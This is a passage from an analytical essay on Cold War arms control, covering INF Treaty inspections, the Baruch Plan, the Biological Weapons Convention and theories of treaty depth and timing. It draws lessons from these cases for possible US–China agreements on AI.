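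CargoScan was not ready until January 1990, and it soon caused a dispute. Soviet officials raised concerns about radiation safety and the storage of the magnetic tapes. The concern about the tapes probably reflected the transparency–security trade-off, since an X-ray that proves a missile is legal also records part of its design. In March Soviet officials took three missiles out of the factory without letting the Americans X-ray them. The American commander had one canister opened, and the secretary of state, James Baker, protested to Shevardnadze. Both governments then sent experts to Votkinsk, who spent five days working through the procedures.

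In return, Soviet inspectors watched a factory at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The factory still made other motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Harahan notes that it was the only American defence plant ever to have Soviet inspectors permanently at its gates.

Some people doubted that the inspections mattered much. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article from January 1988, argued that if inspectors found nothing, suspicious Americans would conclude that the Soviets had hidden the evidence. The article said the main protection was that Moscow had almost no reason to cheat. That argument is stronger for a few hidden missiles than for a large force. A large force would have needed factories, crews and test flights, so the inspections made it much harder to hide.

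### Washington retreats from "anywhere, anytime"

In March 1987 the United States proposed letting inspectors visit suspect sites, meaning places that neither government had listed. This went much further than anything Khrushchev had refused in 1963. In April Gorbachev surprised Shultz by offering more extensive inspections than the Americans were prepared to accept.

That summer Washington dropped the demand. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave two reasons. First, the proposal dated from when each side was going to keep 100 warheads, and a total ban needed less intrusive checks. Second, the inspections would be reciprocal, so Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter sensitive American facilities and private property. The agency concluded that, on balance, the United States was better off without such inspections. According to Time, the Soviet spokesman Gennadi Gerasimov welcomed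 the change.

The first reason is partly right, but a total ban does not remove the risk of a missile hidden at an unlisted site. The second probably mattered more. As long as Moscow rejected intrusive inspections, Washington could demand them without having to accept any itself. Once Gorbachev agreed, American officials had to consider what Soviet inspectors might learn, as Shultz did again in 1988 while preparing for the next treaty. The original demand may still have been sincere. In 1987 the United States kept most of its inspection plan after Moscow agreed, whereas Kissinger had added inspection to his MIRV proposal so that Moscow would refuse it.

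The INF Treaty also complicates the conditional version of the race explanation, in which verification is something two rivals either have or lack. A technical advance, satellites, had made the 1972 agreements possible. Much of the INF system consisted of small teams with lists and measuring tapes, which would have been feasible decades earlier if a Soviet leader had been willing to let them in.

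### Why Gorbachev gave up more

Gorbachev gave the economy as a reason to compromise. In October 1986 he warned his advisers that without compromises the Soviet Union would be drawn into an arms race it would lose, "for we are presently at the limit of our capabilities." Hunt and Reynolds cite estimates that military spending took 20 to 30 per cent of the country's output. But the economy was also weak in 1983, when the Soviet Union walked out of the talks and built more SS-20 bases, and scrapping missiles it had already paid for would not save much money. Economic weakness better explains why Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race than why he accepted these terms.

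The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency gave most of the credit to American persistence and NATO's unity, but it was writing for the Senate committee considering the treaty and had a reason to present the result as a success for American policy. Still, the deployments gave the Soviet Union something to bargain for. The Pershing II could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Gorbachev compared it to "a gun pressed to our temple". Soviet leaders feared it could destroy their command centres before they could respond. American specialists thought they were overestimating its range and accuracy, but the fear made removing the missile valuable to them. The National Security Archive attributes the Soviet military's support for the treaty to this fear, although many officers opposed giving up the shorter-range missiles.

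Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's pressure had backfired by making Soviet leaders more stubborn. He was right about the first years, when the Soviet Union walked out of the talks and built up its forces after the deployments. The deployments may have made an agreement more valuable to Moscow while making Gorbachev's predecessors less willing to negotiate one.

Gorbachev's "new thinking" included the idea that the Soviet Union needed only enough weapons for its security and did not have to match every American one. The Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986 strengthened his fear of nuclear war. But some of the new thinking came from the army and predated his leadership. Savranskaya and Blanton describe studies by a General Staff research institute in 1968 and 1972. Soviet plans assumed that troops would advance 150 kilometres a day through Europe, but the studies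 found that after nuclear strikes they would advance less than 50, and most of them would die of radiation poisoning. Party doctrine required victory, so the generals could not say this openly until Gorbachev took over.

Von Hippel gives part of the credit to the Western Europeans who protested against the missiles and to the American movement for a nuclear freeze. The protesters did not stop the deployment, but they probably had more influence on what governments offered. In April 1982 a White House report called anti-nuclear feeling the administration's most important national security opportunity and challenge, and officials presented their arms proposals as steps towards disarmament. Once Reagan had promised the public zero missiles, he could hardly refuse when Gorbachev agreed to zero. Nixon had faced the same problem in 1970, when Moscow accepted his proposal to defend only the two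 capitals.

The change of Soviet leader fits the timing best. American missiles had been in Europe for more than three years when Gorbachev agreed to negotiate INF separately, and the Soviet economy had been weak for longer. Without the deployments, though, he would have had much less to gain from an INF treaty. The case therefore gives some support to the pretext version, which expects treaties to follow what leaders want, and to Vaynman's theory that political change opens the way to arms control. It also supports the argument that the side losing a race is the one that signs. But the rivalry had not ended when Reagan signed the treaty in December 1987. That May, he had written to a friend that he still believed he was dealing with an "evil empire".

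### The disputed missile and the end of the treaty

The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect expired in 2001, after only 13 years. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, as Gassert, Geiger and Wentker recount, and the State Department raised the matter again in its compliance reports every year until 2018. The accusation concerned a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia said the missile's range was below 500 kilometres, but American inspectors no longer had the right to visit Russian bases and examine it.

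The treaty also created a Special Verification Commission, where either country could raise a complaint. It met 26 times in its first 13 years, mostly to settle practical questions about inspections, according to the U.S. Department of State. Either government could still call a meeting after the inspections ended, but the commission could not force Russia to show the missile, and it did not resolve the dispute.

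The Trump administration announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired on 2 August 2019. Von Hippel thinks the administration also wanted to match China, which had never been a party and was building land-based missiles aimed at American bases and allies in Asia. If so, a Russian violation gave Washington legal grounds to leave, but rivalry with China had already made the treaty less attractive. Even full Russian compliance might not have saved it, because the treaty would still have barred the United States from a kind of missile that China was free to build.

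## A plan that failed and a ban that was broken: the Baruch Plan and the Biological Weapons Convention

The treaties of 1963, 1972 and 1987 each restrained at least one of the two countries, but two other attempts at arms control between them did not. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. In 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons entirely, and the Soviet Union then expanded a secret programme to make them.

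### An owner instead of inspectors

In January 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to work out a policy on international control. The committee relied on five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, with Robert Oppenheimer as their physicist. Leneice Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, explains why the consultants rejected the obvious scheme, in which each country would run its own atomic industry and inspectors would check that nobody made bombs.

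Uranium goes through most of the same steps whether it ends up in a power station or a bomb. Inspectors would therefore have to judge the intentions of a national plant's owners, and do the same at every other stage from the mine onwards. The consultants thought that so many foreign officials would be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Countries would also still compete to build industries that they could turn to weapons, and suspicion alone might push some of them to cheat.

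The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own and run the dangerous activities, including uranium mines and the reactors that made plutonium. Countries could keep the safer ones under licence. Inspectors would not have to prove what a national uranium mine was for, because only the Authority could mine uranium and any national mine would be a violation. Other countries would learn of the violation long before the uranium became a bomb. The Authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

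One part of the report relied on the consultants' expectation that the Authority would supply "denatured" nuclear fuel that nobody could use in a weapon, which is not technically possible (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*).

### Baruch and the veto

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. His speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but added punishments. A country that illegally held a bomb or seized one of the Authority's plants would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

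Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed adding penalties. They saw the plan as a warning system that would give other countries time to respond to a violation, probably by going to war. Baruch thought a warning was not enough, because he estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for a long debate.

The Soviet Union was in the minority in most United Nations bodies, so the veto was its main protection there, and its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give it up. The United States had also wanted the veto a year earlier, because it would not let other countries order American troops into action. Acheson thought the veto was irrelevant, because if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious punishment would be war, and the other countries could fight whether or not anyone had vetoed a resolution. He was probably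 right, but Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

### Who would give up what first

Gromyko presented a Soviet proposal five days after Baruch's speech.

| Subject | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of the world's uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A treaty banning atomic weapons |
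| American bombs | Disposal once the control system worked, with no date | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous plants | Under the Authority's ownership or management | In national hands |
| Inspection | Free access for the Authority's staff | Details left for later; Moscow eventually offered periodic visits |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

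Under the American timetable, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits while the United States went on making bombs. Washington could then abandon the plan, having learned a great deal and given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same objection at the time. He said Moscow had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium, and Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

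Inspection also carried a military risk for the Soviet Union. Foreign inspectors who located its atomic plants would have given the American air force targets, and several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The United States also had a secret to protect, because it still had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and negotiations might have shown Moscow how few.

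The Soviet timetable was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise to discuss inspection later, and Soviet negotiators conceded that nothing guaranteed a second agreement. Millions of American soldiers were going home, while the Soviet Union kept a large army in Europe. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser to Truman, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave Moscow stronger. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm.

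The United States and the Soviet Union both had missiles to destroy under the INF Treaty, so they could destroy them over the same period. In 1946 only the United States had bombs to destroy. In return, the Soviet Union could promise not to build any, though it could later break that promise, and disclose information about its plants and mines that it could not take back. A fairer timetable might have narrowed the gap between the two sides, but they had nothing similar to exchange.

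### A monopoly that lasted four years

In August 1945 Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the talks. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he followed the negotiations closely. In November 1946, after American delegates had attacked Soviet proposals for leaving out control, he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. This was a real change in the Soviet position, but probably not in the Soviet aim. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

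A Soviet diplomat said much the same in private that October. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

American officials disagreed about how long their lead would last. In 1945 Bush and the chemist James Conant estimated that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought 20 years was much more likely. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, told Baruch's team that the Russians did not know much about atomic energy. Anyone who believed Groves would think the plan gave up two decades of superiority. Bush and Conant's estimate, which implied a much smaller sacrifice, proved correct when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The later American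 lead in MIRVs also lasted about four years.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to approve a report based largely on Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Peter Kihss (1946) reported it that day as "a historic agreement on major principles". The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council. Talks continued until November 1949, by which time both the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb.

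Of all the cases, the Baruch Plan looks most like what the race explanation describes. One country was ahead, the other was racing to catch up, and neither would stop. The strong version of the claim still fails, because the same two countries later signed limits while they were still rivals. The case fits the conditional version, but it cannot show which missing condition mattered most. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Satellites did not exist, Stalin would not admit inspectors, and he did not seem to fear an arms race. They think rough parity in both nuclear and conventional forces might have made a bargain easier, though they list it among several remote possibilities.

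The pretext version also explains part of the behaviour. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement, and both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. But each also had good reason to fear the other's terms.

*The Path to AI Arms Control* compares the failed nuclear plans with three proposals for AI: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish the technology, and Gary Marcus's idea of a global governing body. Kissinger and Allison argue that all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. The comparison fits the global body best. A six-month pause would not put a country's laboratories under outside control, and either side could resume work afterwards.

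### A ban without inspectors

In his 1946 speech, Baruch warned against "simple renunciation, unsupported by effective guaranties". The Biological Weapons Convention was that kind of agreement. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check that they comply.

The United States gave up biological weapons before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Its chemical and biological programmes had become a public controversy by 1969, and the Nixon administration began a review that May. On 25 November Nixon abolished the offensive biological programme without asking for anything in return, as NTI's *United States Biological Overview* recounts. Biological weapons act slowly and can spread uncontrollably, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

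Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that July. According to CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the British draft included verification and a ban on research. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed both provisions.

Washington accepted this partly because it had already renounced biological weapons. A treaty would require the United States to give up almost nothing more, so even an unchecked Soviet promise seemed better than none. Insisting on inspectors would probably have ended the talks, because Moscow was still refusing them for nuclear weapons. Inspection would also have been difficult, since vaccine factories use much of the same equipment as weapons plants. And if germ weapons had little military value, as many American officials believed,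 a violation would not matter much.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, the month before they signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement. When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The declaration was false. From 1973 the Soviet government ran part of its weapons programme through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. Pandora Report's *Forging the Biological Weapon Convention* (2025) cites defectors who revealed that Biopreparat had turned smallpox and Marburg virus, which causes severe bleeding, into weapons at sites officially devoted to vaccines. The defence ministry had its own centres, including one at Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals.

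In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, according to EBSCO's *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972*. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence analysts suspected an accidental release from the military site, but the United States had no right to inspect it. The Soviet explanation was hard to disprove from outside because anthrax infects livestock and people can catch it from contaminated meat.

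In 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviets had continued an offensive programme in violation of the convention, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. His admission came 20 years after the convention was signed and 13 years after the deaths. American satellites, by comparison, had found the illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk while it was still under construction.

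Soviet leaders may have suspected the United States of cheating too, partly because American agencies had encouraged them to. Raymond Garthoff, the SALT official, has described how Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer working for the FBI and CIA, falsely told Moscow that a secret American germ programme had survived Nixon's renunciation. It is uncertain how much this influenced Soviet decisions. The United States had also invited Soviet officials to see its former weapons sites, and they were dismissive. A routine inspection system might have convinced them more than an invitation from the country they suspected.

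### A signature without restraint

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention despite their rivalry, but it is a poor counterexample to the strong version of the race explanation because it did not make either country give up biological weapons. The United States had already ended its programme, and the Soviet Union continued its own. The treaty may have made it harder for a later president to restart the American programme, but that would be weak evidence that rivals can restrain each other.

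The conditional version of the claim gets more support. In the spring of 1972 the same Soviet leaders signed agreements on germ weapons, missile defences and missile launchers. They broke the germ ban on a huge scale but largely kept to the launcher limits, which American satellites could check. Hostility was the same in all three cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is that violations of the germ ban were harder to detect, though the launcher limits also suited Moscow better because they let it keep a larger force than the United States.

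### "Talk, but don't sign anything"

In May 2026, the week before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, the R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* used the Biological Weapons Convention to argue against any formal agreement on AI. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, supported talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but warned that binding limits would hold back whichever country honoured them while the other cheated. It argued that counting a model's parameters does not reliably measure its capability, and that a research programme that broke a treaty would look the same as one that complied.

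R Street's other example was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934, after the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The essay blamed both failures on difficult verification and easy defection, but Japan left openly, and the essay acknowledged that governments could measure tonnage. The essay also ignored the ABM and INF treaties. It praised the Moscow–Washington hotline as a channel for communication rather than a source of treaties, although the two governments set it up in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August.

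National Institute for Public Policy (2026) predicts that China's leaders will make sure nobody there obeys AI rules, and compares this with German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. The Soviet comparison is too broad. Moscow broke the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it also destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty while American inspectors watched.

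R Street is right that a state should be wary of a promise it cannot check. But if the convention failed because nobody could detect cheating, its failure supports verification as much as it supports avoiding treaties. The treaties that relied on satellites and inspectors made large violations hard to hide, though they did not stop every violation.

Signing the convention was also much less risky than signing an AI agreement would be. In the sum from the first section, L is what a state loses by keeping a limit while its rival breaks it. Signing added little to L for the United States in 1972, because the country had already given up germ weapons on its own. An AI limit would stop American companies from doing work they want to do, so the United States could lose far more if a rival cheated undetected. R Street's example therefore understates the danger of an unverifiable AI treaty, and it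 gives no reason to reject one that both sides can verify.

Verification might not have saved the convention either. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." If Washington had insisted on inspectors in 1972, Moscow would probably have refused to sign and built the weapons anyway, but the United States would at least have had less reason to believe the Soviet Union had given them up.

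Governments later spent years negotiating a system of checks for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. EBSCO reports that the United States doubted the checks would be fully effective, while Daley also points to disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The Soviet Union had dissolved ten years earlier, so Cold War rivalry cannot explain why the convention still had no inspectors.

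## Whether the treaties came only in thaws, and whether they limited much

Defenders of the strong version of the race explanation can argue that the treaties are not counterexamples. They can say that the United States and the Soviet Union signed only when hostility had eased and they were hardly rivals, or that the treaties barred little that either country wanted to do.

### Hostility before and after each signing

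| Treaty | Before the signing | After the signing |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Berlin Wall, 1961; Cuban missile crisis, October 1962; hotline, June 1963 | American combat troops in Vietnam from 1965; large Soviet missile build-up |
| ABM Treaty and SALT I Interim Agreement, May 1972 | Agreements on Berlin and German borders, 1970–71; American mining of Haiphong, May 1972 | American nuclear alert, October 1973; Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 |
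| INF Treaty, December 1987 | Soviet walkout from the INF talks, November 1983; Gorbachev takes power, March 1985 | Soviet troops leave Afghanistan, February 1989; Soviet Union dissolves, December 1991 |

"The height of the Cold War" is close to accurate for the test ban, which the two governments signed within a year of the Cuban crisis. Tension was already falling by then. Cameron writes that failure in Cuba had persuaded Khrushchev that confrontation was getting him nowhere. But the military competition went on. Days before the signing, McNamara privately told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that both their countries should "continue to expand their forces" under the treaty.

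The 1972 arms control agreements came during détente, which ChinaFile's *U.S.-Soviet Détente and the Future of U.S.-China Relations* (2025) describes as a conscious effort to relax tensions. Nixon had announced an "era of negotiation" in his 1969 inaugural address, and Moscow had since signed agreements on Berlin and on Germany's postwar borders. But the two countries were still in conflict. On 8 May 1972, two weeks before he arrived in Moscow for a summit, Nixon announced the mining of Haiphong, the port through which the Soviet Union supplied North Vietnam. Brezhnev held the summit anyway. In October 1973, during an Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces on nuclear alert to deter Soviet intervention.

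The INF Treaty is harder to classify as a product of either thaw or tension. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, call it a key example of a treaty negotiated amid tense relations, and the INF chapter of Vaynman's book is titled "Agreement at the height of tension". That title fits 1983 better than 1987, when the treaty was signed. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and in November the INF talks collapsed. By December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev had held two summits, but about 100,000 Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan, and the United States was arming their opponents. Arms Control Today (2007) quotes the chief American INF negotiator, Maynard Glitman, who testified in January 1988 that better relations could not rest on arms control alone while disputes over human rights and regional conflicts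 remained.

None of the four treaties dates from the worst moments of the Cold War. In 1961 Khrushchev ended the test moratorium, and in 1983 his successors walked out of the INF talks. After the invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, and the Senate never held one. Hostility evidently made agreement less likely. But the strong version of the claim is that rivalry by itself prevents a binding limit. When the two countries signed each of the four treaties, they were aiming nuclear missiles at each other and competing for influence around the world.

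A thaw was not enough to produce agreement either. The attempt to ban MIRVs failed in 1970, as détente was beginning, and the Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme at the height of détente. The claim that treaties came only in thaws also risks being circular, because arms talks were a large part of what people meant by détente. If signing a treaty counts as proof that the rivalry had lapsed, no treaty could be a counterexample.

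### Gray's paradox

The British strategist Colin Gray turned the first objection into a general rule. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the hostility that makes states need arms control also makes them refuse it, and that once they are on good terms an agreement hardly matters. Arms control was therefore "either impossible or unimportant". Payne (2020), in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*, adds that Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, similarly thought political relations had affected the fate of arms control much more than arms control had affected political relations.

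The INF Treaty supports Gray on that point. Moscow refused the zero option in 1981 and accepted it in 1987, after the Soviet leadership had changed but with much the same missiles in place. According to the National Security Archive, the treaty then cleared the way for negotiations on conventional forces and on tactical nuclear and chemical weapons. Arms control may therefore also improve relations, though Gorbachev's reforms could explain both the treaty and the later talks.

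The claim that the treaties were unimportant is harder to defend, because a treaty signed during a thaw still binds both countries after relations worsen. The ABM Treaty, signed during détente, stayed in force through the invasion of Afghanistan and the crisis of 1983, when neither government could have negotiated anything like it. Egel and Vaynman make the same point about European agreements on military transparency from the end of the Cold War, which continued to reduce risks after relations with Russia had soured. They also note that the United States signed the INF Treaty while the Soviet Union was still violating the ABM Treaty with its radar at Krasnoyarsk.

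In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) restates Gray's case and applies it to current American policy. Dodge points out that Moscow greatly increased the number and lethality of its warheads after the 1972 agreements. However, the agreements did not limit warheads, so the build-up is not evidence that Moscow ignored them.

Gray's rule is also hard to test with a few famous cases, because a supporter can explain every failure by hostility and every success by saying that relations must have been good enough. Testing it requires a measure of political conditions that does not depend on whether a treaty followed.

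### How doubt about an enemy can help

Vaynman catalogues about 225 agreements since 1713. They include demilitarised zones and terms that victors imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so the total does not show how often evenly matched enemies accept limits. The evidence on timing is more useful. In a 2014 dissertation that was the forerunner of the book, Vaynman analysed agreements from 1816 to 2007 and found that they were more likely when one of the countries was going through a change of leadership or public unrest. The result held after controlling for other causes of arms control.

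Vaynman's explanation is that upheaval makes an enemy harder to predict. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat has no reason to negotiate. When a new leader takes over or mass protests break out, that assessment may be out of date. The government only has to become less certain, for example by lowering its estimate of the chance of cheating from 90 per cent to 60 per cent. It need not believe that the new leader is a reformer.

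Some invented numbers show why that can be enough. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state. Undetected cheating by its enemy would cost it 100, but cheating that inspectors caught early would cost it only 4. Admitting the enemy's inspectors costs it 1, because they may learn secrets. At a 90 per cent chance of cheating, even a treaty with inspections is a bad bargain:

(0.1 × 10) − (0.9 × 4) − 1 = −3.6.

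At 60 per cent, the same treaty is just worth signing:

(0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 4) − 1 = +0.6.

Without inspectors, the result at 60 per cent would be −56. The state still thinks its enemy will probably cheat, but it can now risk finding out, provided that it can watch closely. Vaynman calls this route *risking*.

In the other route, *hedging*, two states start out expecting each other to behave. They may rely on informal restraint, since formal checks cost money and expose secrets. If politics in one of them becomes unstable, the other may want the understanding in writing, with light reporting. Vaynman's example is the Lahore Declaration of February 1999, which India and Pakistan signed after elections changed the government in both countries. They agreed to notify each other of missile tests, but within months they were fighting at Kargil in Kashmir.

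Vaynman opens the book with the INF talks as an example of risking. On 10 September 1987, Reagan's advisers met in Miami to discuss the talks, starting with how much verification to demand, and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet officials had similar doubts about Washington. In December 1986 they had noted that Reagan was in a "serious position" at home after the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the midterm elections. Vaynman thinks the doubts on both sides probably made the treaty possible.

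The statistics cannot easily separate a rival's uncertainty about a new leader from a real change in what that leader wants. Some of Vaynman's other cases help, because the new leaders looked unlikely to seek agreements. Menachem Begin, who made peace with Egypt in 1979, was a nationalist who had opposed giving up territory, and a Hindu nationalist party governed India at the time of the Lahore Declaration. The Soviet record is less helpful. Yuri Andropov succeeded Brezhnev in November 1982 and Konstantin Chernenko succeeded Andropov in February 1984, but neither change led to a treaty, and the Soviets walked out of the INF talks under Andropov. These two exceptions don't disprove a theory about averages, but they suggest that Gorbachev's own aims mattered as much as American uncertainty about them.

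The theory also fits the earlier treaties less well. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in power for more than two years when they signed the test ban, and the shock that preceded it was an international crisis. The treaty had no inspectors, although Vaynman expects enemies who fear deception to insist on close monitoring. The two countries may not have needed them, since each could already detect the other's atmospheric tests from outside its borders. In 1972 the United States had considerable unrest over Vietnam, but Nixon and Brezhnev were both familiar figures.

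Even so, Vaynman's work weakens the first objection, that the treaties came only in thaws. States can also be unsure whether they face settled hostility or a thaw. Reagan's advisers in the Miami hotel room could not yet tell, and they went on negotiating.

### Rivals with a position to protect

Cameron argues that the United States and the Soviet Union had a reason to agree even without a thaw. They dominated world politics, and both feared changes that might end that dominance or drag them into a war with each other. Arms control helped them preserve what the political scientist Hedley Bull called "the existing distribution of power".

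In 1963 the main worry was West Germany. Cameron, drawing on the historian Marc Trachtenberg, argues that Khrushchev had threatened West Berlin partly because he feared West Germany would get nuclear weapons and try to change its borders. Kennedy's secretary of state, Dean Rusk, thought Moscow might treat a West German nuclear force as a reason for war. The test ban made it much harder for any signatory to develop a first bomb. It also came with an unwritten bargain. West Germany would have less reason to want a bomb if the Soviet Union left West Berlin alone, and it would be wise to stay non-nuclear if it wanted the United States to keep protecting the city. Washington promised to keep a large force in West Germany more or less permanently.

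The next worry was that nuclear weapons would spread to more countries. McNamara named seven that might soon build them: China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. China tested a bomb in October 1964, although the CIA considered its economy "near the margin of bare subsistence". American officials feared that other poor countries would follow. The superpowers then worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which many of their allies resented.

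Joint dominance explains the 1972 agreements less well, because they put no limits on other countries. Cameron links them to a different motive, discontent at home and among allies over the cost of the Cold War. Joint dominance hardly explains the INF Treaty at all, because it left China free to build the missiles the two superpowers gave up.

The United States and China lead all other countries in AI, so they could share an interest of this kind. But the test ban hindered newcomers more than the powers that already had the bomb, whereas a limit on the most capable AI models would restrain the two leaders first and could help other countries catch up unless those countries joined it too.

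### The depth of a treaty

The second objection is that states may comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. By the 1990s many scholars had noticed that governments nearly always comply with treaties, even when nobody threatens to punish them, and some concluded that punishment was unimportant. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, answered with an analogy. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have hurt the music in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less. She attends 15 concerts there and 15 in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few mistakes, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her district's orchestras have switched to easier pieces.

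States also choose which treaties to attempt, so Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's *depth*, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so they suggest comparing the treaty's terms with either conditions at signing or the trend in the years before.

They expect deep treaties to be rare because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their model, two countries each charge a 100 per cent tariff. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but the reasoning also applies to weapons, where retaliation would mean building them again.

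Downs and colleagues consider the SALT I Interim Agreement shallow because it kept land-based launchers at the existing level and allowed more missiles on submarines. SALT II was not much deeper. It let land-based missiles with multiple warheads increase by 40 per cent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent.

For submarines, however, the result depends on which of their two yardsticks is used. The Soviet Union could add to the fleet it had in 1972, but it had to stop about 20 modern submarines short of the trend the Americans had forecast, which is a real restraint if the forecast was right.

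The test ban changed little at once, since neither superpower was testing in the atmosphere in the summer of 1963. But it seems unlikely that both would have stopped atmospheric testing for good without a treaty. The earlier moratorium had collapsed, and the American armed services wanted to return to atmospheric tests. France and China, which did not sign, carried out 73 atmospheric tests between them by 1980, though they are an imperfect comparison because they were developing their first weapons. The ban did little to limit the development of new warheads, since both superpowers moved their tests underground.

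The ABM Treaty constrained the United States more as time passed. In 1972 neither government was about to build a large missile defense system, but by the 1980s the treaty restricted Reagan's plans, and in 2002 the United States withdrew to build defenses it prohibited. Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that an agreement's purpose can change over time, and that different supporters may expect to benefit at different times. How much an agreement limits its parties can also change, so judging a treaty by the year it was signed can be misleading.

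The INF Treaty was the deepest of the four. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*, quote Reagan's remark at the signing that, unlike earlier treaties, it "didn't simply codify the status quo." The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them nearly new. Downs and colleagues agree that it was deeper than SALT, but they doubt how much it proves. They argue that the Soviet political system was changing so fast that the country's earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. They add that nobody would judge NATO's success by comparing Germany's conduct as a member with its conduct during the Second World War.

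Gorbachev might have scrapped some missiles even without the INF Treaty. In December 1988 he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. But the United States would almost certainly have kept its missiles in Europe without the treaty, because its political system had not changed and NATO was still deploying them in 1987. Even if the treaty restrained only one of the rivals, it is a counterexample to the strong version of the claim, despite both objections.

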